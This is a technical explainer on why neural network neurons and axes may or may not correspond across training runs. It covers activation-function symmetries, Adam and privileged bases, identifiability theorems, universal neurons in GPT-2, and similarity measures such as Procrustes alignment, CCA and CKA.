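An activation function that acts on each neuron separately does not commute with most rotations. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The difference between the two results depends on the input, so no fixed change to the next layer's weights could correct it in general.

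The axes of such a layer form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats them differently from other axes. Reordering and rescaling change the list of neurons but keep each neuron on its own axis. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a statistician's notebook, argues that if networks have something like the rotation problem of factor analysis, a neuron that responds to one person's face may be an accident of the starting weights, since an equivalent network would spread the same information over many neurons. This is correct for a linear layer, but in a ReLU or tanh layer, reordering, rescaling and sign flips produce equivalent networks that all contain a neuron for the face, though its position in the list may change.

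Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have both kinds of layer. Some of their neurons have activation functions, but their attention heads, which move information between places in a text, contain steps without one. A head in the original design compares two lists of numbers, known as queries and keys, by multiplying them. Zhao and colleagues show that an invertible change to the queries leaves the result unchanged if the keys undergo the matching inverse change. The matrices that carry a head's output allow similar changes, and swapping whole heads also leaves the network's output the same.

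The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each piece of text. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Rotating the stream does no harm if every matrix that reads or writes absorbs the rotation, so in principle the stream could use any axes. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that trained models use some axes differently from others. In a model with 200 million weights and 1,280 residual coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, whose values would follow a bell curve. The real values had much heavier tails, and a random rotation removed them.

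They tested several explanations for the extreme values. The standard normalisation step depends slightly on the axes, but the extreme values remained when they replaced it with a version that does not. Rotating every matrix of the trained model barely changed its loss, so its computations did not need those axes. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between its residual stream and its layers. It performed as well as a model without the rotation, but its extreme values moved from the stream's axes to the axes on which the layers read and wrote. Something in training had therefore favoured the axes on which the program stored the weights.

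### Why Adam can favour some axes

The main suspected cause is Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients. On the first step this leaves only the gradient's sign, so all weights with a nonzero gradient move by almost the same amount.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 1. If the experimenter rotates the axes by 45 degrees so that the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), the step's coordinates change in the same way, and training proceeds as before. Adam's first step has equal components along the two axes in both cases, so rotating the axes turns the actual step by 45 degrees. Adam's path therefore depends on the axes, even when the loss doesn't.

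That dependence does not explain why features line up with the axes, and Elhage and colleagues presented their conclusion as provisional, but later experiments support it. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a language model with 12 million weights that showed the effect when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that rotating the gradients before Adam computes their averages greatly reduced the heavy tails and effectively eliminated the extreme values.

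This seems to help two runs agree on axes only slightly. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each residual coordinate of one language model with its most correlated coordinate in another. On new sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but the correlation was higher on the models' own axes in all 12 pairs of models. The gap was about as large for two runs of the same model from different seeds, where the correlation on the original axes was 0.30. The best rotation they found gave much higher correlations than the original axes. In a separate comparison of runs at five model sizes, the gap averaged 0.003 before training, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

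So the axes of the residual stream are slightly privileged, largely because of training, but their numbering is still arbitrary. Adam applies the same rule to coordinate 10 as to coordinate 400, so the exchangeability argument still holds, and de Varda and colleagues had to search for each coordinate's partner.

### What the function reveals about the weights

Changes other than reordering, rescaling and sign flips might also preserve a network's function. If none do, the function determines every neuron up to those three changes. Mathematicians have proved several results of this type, known as identifiability theorems.

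Each ReLU neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a line in the input plane (or a flat surface, if there are more inputs), and the network's output has a crease there. In the three-neuron example, the first neuron's crease is the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0. Crossing it changes the output's slope by the outgoing weight times the incoming weights, 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). An observer can measure that product but not its factors, so the neuron's scale remains unknown. The observer also can't tell from the creases which neuron is first, second or third.

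Creases from deeper neurons bend where they cross creases from earlier layers, and the bends reveal the weights between the layers. Rolnick and Körding (2019) put this into practice in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. By choosing inputs and observing only the outputs, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Their theorem covers deeper networks if the creases of every two connected neurons cross and each region between creases has its own slope, apart from a negligible set of special cases.

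Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function computed by a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights, up to reordering the hidden neurons and flipping the signs of their weights, as long as the network has no superfluous neurons. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) extends the proof to networks with several outputs. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* covers deep tanh networks under conditions that almost all choices of weights satisfy, such as no weight being zero.

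Results for deep ReLU networks are weaker. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each one, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to the order and scale of its neurons, excluding degenerate alternatives. So no other kind of weight change preserves the function of every network, though a particular trained network might still allow one. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, dropped the condition on widths and showed that a whole region of weight settings is identifiable up to order and scale whenever the input and every hidden layer have at least two coordinates.

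Other regions are not. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, list several ways in which a network can have extra freedom:

- A neuron may never switch on for any input, in which case small changes to its incoming weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers may never be active together, so the weight between them does nothing.
- A later layer may flatten distinctions that earlier layers made, and with them the effect of some earlier weights.

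These exceptions occupy a substantial part of the space of weights. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that extra freedom becomes more common as networks get deeper and less common as the input and the layers get wider together. Removing useless neurons does not always eliminate this freedom. Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks that no smaller network could replace but whose weights could still vary continuously without changing the function they compute.

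A small case shows how two networks can compute one function with different neurons. For any inputs *x* and *y*,

ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*y*) + ReLU(−*x* − *y*) = ReLU(−*x*) + ReLU(−*y*) + ReLU(*x* + *y*)

At *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, for instance, both sides equal 3. Each side is a network of three neurons, with creases along the same three lines. But each neuron on the left is active exactly where its counterpart on the right is inactive, so reordering and positive scaling cannot turn one set into the other. The equality depends on the three sets of incoming weights adding up to zero, so a small random change to the weights would break it.

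Apart from such exceptions, the theorems show that a network's function determines its neurons more tightly than a linear autoencoder's function determines its coordinates. Two runs that learned exactly the same function would have the same neurons, up to order and scale or sign. But training does not make two runs learn exactly the same function, and the theorems do not guarantee that nearly equal functions have nearly equal weights, which Phuong and Lampert treat as a separate problem.

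### Relabelled copies and different solutions

Reordering, rescaling and sign flips produce copies of one solution, which all give the same output for any input. The networks described earlier disagreed on some predictions after a tiny change to one starting weight, so they must have been different solutions.

A standard toy problem, exclusive or (XOR), makes the distinction concrete. The network should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Network B computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). Both have two neurons and make no errors:

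| Input | Correct output | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Network A's neurons detect which input is larger, while B's count how many inputs are on. A's activations are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no reordering, rotation or other rule could reconstruct B's activations from them. The reverse is also impossible, because B's activations are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The networks' outputs can also differ outside the four training inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), A gives 0 and B gives 1.

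Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions. These fell into two families that computed different functions. The researchers also measured how similar each network's activations were for every pair of inputs, and these similarities were nearly uncorrelated between the families.

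A nonlinear network can settle in minima that differ in substance, and which one it reaches may depend on the seed. PCA and linear autoencoders do not vary in this way when the variances are distinct. With five variables and a two-coordinate code, Kunin and colleagues' analysis gives ten planes where the slope of the reconstruction error is zero, one for each pair of principal components. Only the plane of the top two components is a minimum. From each of the other nine, some small rotation reduces the error, so training can continue downhill. The objective is non-convex in the weights, as it is for most neural networks, but every minimum gives the same plane.

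Spare neurons can also change a layer's pattern of similarity without changing the network's function. Adding the counting neuron ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) to network A with an outgoing weight of 0 leaves A's function unchanged. Multiplying its incoming weights by 100 makes its activations much larger than those of the other two neurons, and A's hidden layer then looks much more like B's. Theiss and colleagues proved that a fixed function allows a wider range of patterns as the layer gains neurons, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. Choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares eliminates such neurons. It also leaves a single pattern of similarity for each of the six XOR solutions, but the two families remain distinct.

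An analyst comparing two runs can undo a reordering by searching for the best pairing of neurons, however many orders are possible, and can remove differences of scale by measuring similarity with correlation. But neither method will match a neuron that counts inputs to one that compares them.

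## Whether single neurons reappear once they are matched

A neuron's number is arbitrary, so finding neuron 10 again means searching the whole second run for it. If Sankaran is right that networks spread their features over many neurons, the search will usually fail. In such searches, most neurons in the first layer of one image network had a reasonably close counterpart, but only a few percent of neurons in language models did.

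### How to pair neurons from two runs

The analyst runs both networks on the same inputs and records every neuron's activations. If two neurons respond strongly to the same inputs, their activations have a high correlation, whatever their positions or scales. With three neurons in each run, the correlations might be:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
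| A3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Many-to-one matching takes the highest number in each row. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B2, and B3 is unmatched. The average correlation is 0.8.

One-to-one matching uses each neuron once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Of the six possible pairings, the best is A1 with B3, A2 with B1 and A3 with B2, for a total of 1.9 and an average of 0.63. This separates A1 and B1, the most similar pair in the table, because any pairing that keeps them together has a total of at most 1.7.

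A real layer has far too many possible pairings to list, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) uses one-to-one matching for compression, lining up the neurons of similar layers so that a single set of weights can replace those layers.

Many-to-one matching tests whether a neuron's behaviour occurs anywhere in the other run. One-to-one matching tests whether two layers are reordered copies of each other. The average similarity from many-to-one matching is never lower than from one-to-one matching, and it can hide cases where one run uses two neurons to do what the other does with one.

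Either method can produce fairly high correlations even when no neuron has recurred, because the best of several thousand candidates will usually resemble the target somewhat. One control is to rotate one of the layers at random, which keeps its information but changes its axes, and then match again. If individual neurons recur, they should match better than the rotated axes do.

### What matching found in image networks

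In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights. All four had nearly the same design as AlexNet, an early deep network, and learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then compared units in the same layer of different networks. A unit here is a pattern detector that the network applies at every location in the image.

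| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Even in the first layer, the best correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. For units with strong counterparts, one-to-one and many-to-one matching mostly gave the same partner. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces and another only five, so the sixth would have to be paired with an almost unrelated unit. They repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same.

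A unit with no single counterpart in another network may still correspond to a combination of a few units there. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The predictions used an average of 4.7 of the 96 units in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second. In the first layer, a moderate penalty raised the prediction error only from 0.170 to 0.172, but the stronger penalty that reduced the average to 4.7 units raised it to 0.235.

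The deeper layers were much harder to predict. In layer 4 the error was 0.478 with no penalty, hardly better than the 0.488 under the heaviest penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether those layers differed between networks or their method had failed to find good weights.

They also used the weights to group first-layer units from two networks. Most of the smallest groups contained one unit from each network. Some larger groups contained four units from each, and the two sets of four spanned roughly the same four-dimensional subspace. Sankaran doubted that an analyst could match a neuron to another neuron or to a group of neurons, but in these early layers one or the other was often possible.

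Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched for groups of neurons, of any size, that match between two layers. Two groups match if weighted sums of the activations in each can reproduce every neuron in the other, with an error of at most a fraction *ε* of that neuron's length (the square root of its summed squared activations). They reason that the next layer receives only weighted sums, so groups that span the same subspace can supply it with the same information. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers, removes any that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce, and repeats until it finds none to remove.

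Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different starting weights in each experiment, using VGG and ResNet designs on ImageNet and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In most convolutional layers the largest match was small, and in deep networks it was almost empty. Layers near the input or output sometimes matched better, which the researchers attribute to the networks sharing the same images and correct answers. Even there, very few single neurons or small groups matched.

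These results look much worse than those for AlexNet's early layers, but the test is also stricter. If two neurons have a correlation of *r* and their activations average zero, one can reproduce the other with an error of √(1 − *r*²) times the length of the other's activation vector. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves an error of 0.87, and reducing the error to 0.5 requires a correlation of 0.87. Removing one neuron can also lead to the removal of others, because they may have needed it for their own match. Wang and colleagues asked whether their measure was at fault, and a reply titled *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) argued that it probably was.

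Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) complain in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* that studies typically examine a handful of models with one dataset and one measure of similarity, which is a broader reason for caution about this literature.

### Axes that matter but differ between runs

Neurons might match poorly because their axes are arbitrary, like the code coordinates of a linear autoencoder. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this idea on an image network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They proceeded as follows:

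1. Apply a random rotation to the first layer's totals, before the activation function.
2. Freeze that layer and retrain all the later ones on the same data.
3. Rotate and freeze the second layer, retrain the rest, and continue through the network.

The later layers could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell sharply, about as far as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. Rotating a single layer also lowered accuracy, particularly deeper in the network. So the axes were not arbitrary, at least for this network.

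Brown and colleagues then asked whether different runs settle on the same axes. Theory gives a reason to expect this in very wide networks, because with infinitely many neurons the randomness in the starting weights averages out. Earlier experiments seemed to show the same at practical widths. Researchers reordered one network's neurons to match another's, then averaged the two networks' weights. For wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the error by less than 2%, as if the networks were nearly reordered copies of each other.

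When Brown and colleagues widened a ResNet-20, a small image network, to up to 32 times its original width, the correlation between neurons under the best one-to-one matching stayed nearly constant and far below 1. Averaging two networks did become less harmful as width increased, but this was also true when they skipped reordering the neurons to match, and when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate averaging largely because they are robust to noise.

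Brown and colleagues also found that two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image networks with different starting weights, designs and training data and found that their axes agreed more than chance would predict. Both results could be right, despite the apparent conflict, because the studies used different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, while *Soft Matching Distance* tested whether agreement changed as the axes gradually rotated. Suppose the average match is 0.5 between untrained networks, 0.4 between trained ones, and 0.3 when one of the trained networks is rotated. Training has then made the neurons less alike, though they still match better than random axes. Untrained neurons might match well because many of them respond to something crude, such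 as overall brightness.

Separate runs agreed much more when they shared their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a second network, froze them there, and trained the second network's remaining layers from new random weights. Sharing just two blocks significantly increased the match between neurons, both in a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Sharing also made it easier to attach the lower half of one network to the upper half of the other with no translation between them, which works only if coordinates with the same index in both networks have the same content.

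They suspected that the residual stream was carrying the shared axes to later layers. To test this, they modified a ResNet-20 so that its stream contained no activation functions. The match was about the same as in the ordinary version, so a purely linear stream is not necessary. However, both versions still had connections that skip over layers, and these could be responsible for the match.

The basis matters within each run but differs between runs, much like the two XOR networks described earlier, which solve the same problem with different neurons. This differs from both of the older problems that Sankaran names. Factor analysis allows free rotation, whereas rotating this network's layers ruined its accuracy. Label switching changes only the order, and even the best reordering left the neurons far from identical.

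Sorting such neurons by variance would not help, because the two lists would still contain different neurons. A privileged basis does not solve the problem either. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that such a basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. An analyst can reasonably study what a neuron does in one run, but needs separate evidence that another run has the same neuron.

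### The few neurons that language models share

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different seeds. They compared neurons in the feed-forward layers, which have activation functions. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They repeated this with randomly rotated layers and subtracted those correlations from the real ones. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, the average of this difference over the four models, was above 0.5.

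Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT2-small, so size can't be the whole explanation. These shares aren't directly comparable with those for AlexNet, because Li and colleagues did not subtract a baseline.

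A neuron's correlation with its best match was usually similar across the four other models. The gap between the highest and lowest of these four correlations averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for the universal ones. Matched neurons also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

Most of the universal neurons that the researchers inspected had clear interpretations. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to:

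- a letter of the alphabet, with universal examples for 18 of the 26 letters
- a property of the previous token, such as whether it contains a comma
- the position in the text
- grammatical features such as plurals and negation
- topics, including separate neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America

Some universal neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One raises the probability that the next token is a number between 1700 and 2050, which is usually a year. Others lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis. In all five models, neurons that promote tokens became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them near the final layers.

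One unusual neuron in the final layer hardly favours any token over another, but seems to control how confident the model is. When the researchers increased its activation, the model's probabilities became more evenly spread, while the correct token's rank stayed mostly the same.

The count of 1,253 overstates the number of distinct functions, because many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, 105 neurons respond to the marker at the start of a text, and many-to-one matching lets them all share a counterpart. But very few of these neurons have identical weights, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates may respond to the same common features but different rare ones. If so, the same could be true of counterparts in different runs, since correlations over ordinary text mostly reflect common features.

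Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT2-small, apparently the same ones, through training. They used 5 million tokens and scored each pair of models separately. The percentage of universal neurons rose slowly and depended heavily on the threshold:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
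| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. In the last two layers the figure was consistently above 90%.

Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal neurons matter more by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about how many non-universal neurons they removed. In one place it says all of them, which would be about 94% of the total, and it would be astonishing if removing that many barely changed the predictions. In another place it calls them control neurons, which might mean a smaller sample.

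Most recently, de Varda and colleagues found that models' own axes have only a small advantage over random ones in the residual stream. They note that in image networks and the brain's sensory areas, individual units come much closer to the best alignment any rotation could achieve. They suggest that language models may have to reuse the same units for many purposes, from grammar to reasoning, but leave open whether the difference comes from language itself or from current models.

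### Whether specialisation explains the difference

Gurnee and colleagues' statistics support Sankaran's premise that specialised features are easier to find again. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one particular thing. The activations of non-universal neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated influences tends to do.

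Distributed neurons, which each combine many features, should be harder to match across runs than neurons that detect a single feature. Suppose a neuron adds up 20 uncorrelated features with equal weight and variance, and its best partner in the other run does the same with 20 features, only 5 of which are shared. Their correlation is 5/20, or 0.25. Two neurons that detect the same single feature have a correlation of 1. Even if both runs learned all the same features, distributed neurons will match only if they also combine them in the same way.

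However, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would match perfectly if the second run also had a neuron for cats and cars. De Varda and colleagues therefore treat whether an axis recurs and whether it is interpretable as separate questions. Sankaran's inference from "distributed" to "hard to match" is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily hold.

A neuron that detects a single feature perfectly could still have no match in the next run. Li and colleagues found that some units in one network had no counterpart in another, and they interpret these units as rare features that networks do not always learn.

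Neurons may also recur because the task requires them. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this for two networks in which a linear map plus a constant relates one network's totals before the activation function to the other's, at two successive layers. In a ReLU network, each neuron's output has a crease where the neuron switches on. If inputs fall on both sides of the crease and the next layer uses the neuron, the next layer's totals have the crease too. A linear map cannot remove a crease, so the other network must have a neuron that switches on at the same place. Every neuron that meets these conditions therefore has its own counterpart in the other network, up to scale.

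The theorem guarantees a match for at least *m*/*d* of a layer's neurons, where *d* is the layer's width and *m* is the fewest neurons that a network of that design can use and still solve the task. If the task needs 60 neurons, at least 60% must match in a layer of 100, but the guarantee falls to 6% in a layer of 1,000. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. Neither the theorem nor these versions apply to the two XOR networks, because no linear map relates their hidden layers.

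The existing data don't show whether neurons recur because they are useful or because they are specialised. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, which suggests that they are useful, since training penalised large weights. They also have the most specialised activations. None of these studies trained networks to be more or less specialised while holding the neurons' usefulness fixed. In the first layer of an image network, neurons may also recur because each detector has only a few weights and so can learn fewer different things, as Wang and colleagues point out.

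The neurons most likely to reappear are early image detectors and a small group of language-model neurons with narrow, frequently useful functions. Most other neurons have no close individual counterpart in another run, even after the best reordering. Li and colleagues' groups of four units show that the information can still be present, because two sets of neurons can span the same subspace without any neuron in one set resembling a neuron in the other.

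## When two runs share a subspace but not its axes

In the simplest case of a shared subspace, one run's features are a rotation of the other's. Suppose the first run has two uncorrelated features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, each with variance 1, and the second run has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

*g*₁ = (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2 and *g*₂ = (*f*₂ − *f*₁)/√2

Ignoring sign, each new feature has a correlation of only 0.71 with either of the originals. But one rotation recovers both originals exactly, because (*g*₁ − *g*₂)/√2 is *f*₁ and (*g*₁ + *g*₂)/√2 is *f*₂. With more features, one-to-one matches almost disappear. If a random rotation mixes 512 such features, the typical correlation between an old feature and a new one is about 0.04, even though the rotation loses no information.

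Sankaran calls it subspace stability when different runs return different axes for nearly the same subspace. Principal components with nearly equal variances show the same pattern. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) mention a comparable account of SAEs, in which latents lie in subspaces that recur across runs.

If two runs differ only by a rotation, PCA can often find common axes for them. Running PCA on each run's features gives the same components, up to sign, wherever the variances are distinct. PCA fails in the 45-degree example because both variances are 1.

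### How Procrustes alignment finds the rotation

Let *X* and *Y* be the feature tables of two runs on the same inputs, with each column centered. Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation *R* that minimises ‖*X* − *YR*‖², the sum of squared differences between the entries. A rotation does not change the sum of squares of *Y*, so

‖*X* − *YR*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 tr(*R*ᵀ*Y*ᵀ*X*)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on *R*, so the task is to make that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes *Y*ᵀ*X* as *UDV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations and *D* is diagonal, with entries *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on that are never negative. Moving *V*ᵀ to the front, which leaves the trace unchanged, gives

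tr(*R*ᵀ*UDV*ᵀ) = tr(*V*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*UD*) = *σ*₁*q*₁₁ + *σ*₂*q*₂₂ + …

The *q*'s are the diagonal entries of *V*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*U*. This matrix is a product of rotations and therefore a rotation itself, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when they all equal 1 on the diagonal, which makes the matrix the identity and gives

*R* = *UV*ᵀ

Murphy and Brostow (2026) use the same solution in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Sankaran's paper prints the solution as *U*ᵀ*V*, which looks like a slip. In the 45-degree example, dividing *Y*ᵀ*X* by the number of inputs gives a matrix with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). That matrix is already a rotation, so it is *R*, and the remaining error is zero.

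No such formula exists for three or more runs, so a program rotates each run towards the current average, recomputes the average and repeats. Sankaran then scores subspace stability as the average squared distance between the aligned runs and their mean, so a lower score means greater stability.

When there are many more features than inputs, a rotation can bring even two unrelated tables close together, so a good fit can be misleading. The safest check is to fit the rotation on some inputs and measure the error on others.

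### Canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment

Procrustes alignment allows only rotations, but two runs can share a subspace without being rotations of each other. The linear autoencoder codes (*s*₁, *s*₂) and (*s*₁ + *s*₂, 3*s*₂) are an example. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows for all such cases. It chooses one weighted sum of features from each run, with weights *a* and *b*, so that the two sums have the highest possible correlation:

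*ρ*₁ = max *a*ᵀ*S*_XY *b* / √(*a*ᵀ*S*_X *a* · *b*ᵀ*S*_Y *b*)

Here *S*_X and *S*_Y are the covariance matrices within each run, and *S*_XY holds the covariances between the two runs. CCA then repeatedly finds the most correlated pair of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Any invertible linear change to either run leaves the score the same, because the weights can undo it.

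An average score of 0.5 could mean moderate agreement in every direction, or perfect agreement in half of them and none in the rest. CCA also gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones. Most of a network's variation tends to lie in a small subspace, and the many noisy directions outside it can produce spuriously high correlations. A variant called SVCCA therefore keeps only the top principal components of each run before applying CCA. This makes the result depend on the features' scale again, as it does in PCA.

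Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each run relates the inputs to one another. The table *XX*ᵀ has an entry for every pair of inputs, which is the dot product of their features. In its linear form, CKA measures how closely *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ agree:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the features changes *X* to *XR*, but (*XR*)(*XR*)ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, so CKA stays the same. Multiplying every feature by the same number doesn't change it either. But stretching a single feature does. If the second run has *f*₁ and 5*f*₂ instead of *f*₁ and *f*₂, CKA falls from 1 to 0.73, while both canonical correlations remain 1.

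| Change to one run's features | Correlation between matched single features | Procrustes error | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New order | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotation | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Every feature doubled | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| One feature stretched | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Any other invertible linear map | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |

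Researchers disagree about which changes a measure of representational similarity should ignore. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, want it to ignore exactly the changes that leave the model's output probabilities the same. They contrast this with Kornblith and colleagues' argument that it should ignore only rotations, partly because the relative sizes of activations matter for the task.

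*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) follows a random walk through the weights of a two-layer linear network. Along the walk, the hidden features change continuously while the output stays exactly the same, so a low CKA score need not reflect a difference in what two networks compute. But the solutions also differ in their sensitivity to noise. CCA can miss this difference, which may matter to an analyst.

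### Sankaran's experiment with simulated cells

In 2021, Sankaran tested subspace stability on 10,000 simulated 64-by-64-pixel images of cells. Because he generated the images, he knew their true causes, such as the number of cells, the sizes of three cell types, and how strongly cells clustered or mixed. Each simulated patient's prognosis was a weighted sum of these causes, with no added noise.

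He compared three ways of learning features:

- A convolutional network learned to predict prognosis and supplied 512 features from its last hidden layer.
- A variational autoencoder, whose code includes some randomness, supplied 64 features and did not use the prognosis.
- A random-feature model cut small patches out of training images and measured how strongly each patch matched a new image. It supplied 1,048 features, and its patches needed no training.

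Each method learned from 15%, 50% or 90% of the images. Sankaran used the rest to test which features predicted prognosis, because testing on the same images would have made features look more important than they were. He trained every combination of method and percentage on 20 bootstrap samples, making 180 models in total. He then reduced each model's features to a few dimensions, either with PCA or with sparse components analysis, a variant that favours components with few large weights. Finally, he used Procrustes alignment to put the 20 repeats on common axes.

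Before alignment, the features of different runs did not correspond to each other, and clusters of learned features correlated with several causes at once, rather than each feature matching a single cause. After alignment, the random features varied least between repeats, the autoencoder's varied more and the convolutional network's varied most. Features learned from 15% of the images were highly unstable and had little association with prognosis. Larger training sets gave more stable features.

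The random-feature model shows how different the two kinds of stability can be. Its individual features come from randomly chosen patches, so there is no reason for feature 10 to be the same in two runs, yet its aligned features were the most stable of all. A stable subspace therefore doesn't show that a model has learned much. The random features were still useful, since they were selected as predictors of prognosis more often than the autoencoder's features in a separate test.

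That test repeatedly fitted a regression to random halves of the data and recorded how often each aligned feature entered it. Sankaran calls this frequency selection stability, and it only makes sense once alignment has given "feature 3" the same meaning in every repeat. The results varied more between repeats for later features than for the first few. Selection also worked best when half the images were used to learn the features and half for the test, because using 90% for learning left too few for the test.

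The ranking of the three methods is rough evidence because it comes from plots of only the first two aligned dimensions. In these plots, lines join the 20 positions of each image, and shorter lines mean greater stability. Each repeat changed both the data sample and the training run, so the convolutional network's instability could come from its random starting weights, its sensitivity to the sample, or both.

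Sankaran also applied the method to images of breast tumours from 41 patients. Each pixel had one of seven labels for types of tumour and immune cell. He cut the images into patches and used those from 32 patients to learn features, including four patients for tuning the models. The models predicted the ratio of tumour to immune cells in a patch, so this tested the method rather than a medical prognosis. Five of the six combinations of learner and reduction method predicted the ratio better than a regression on simple pixel counts.

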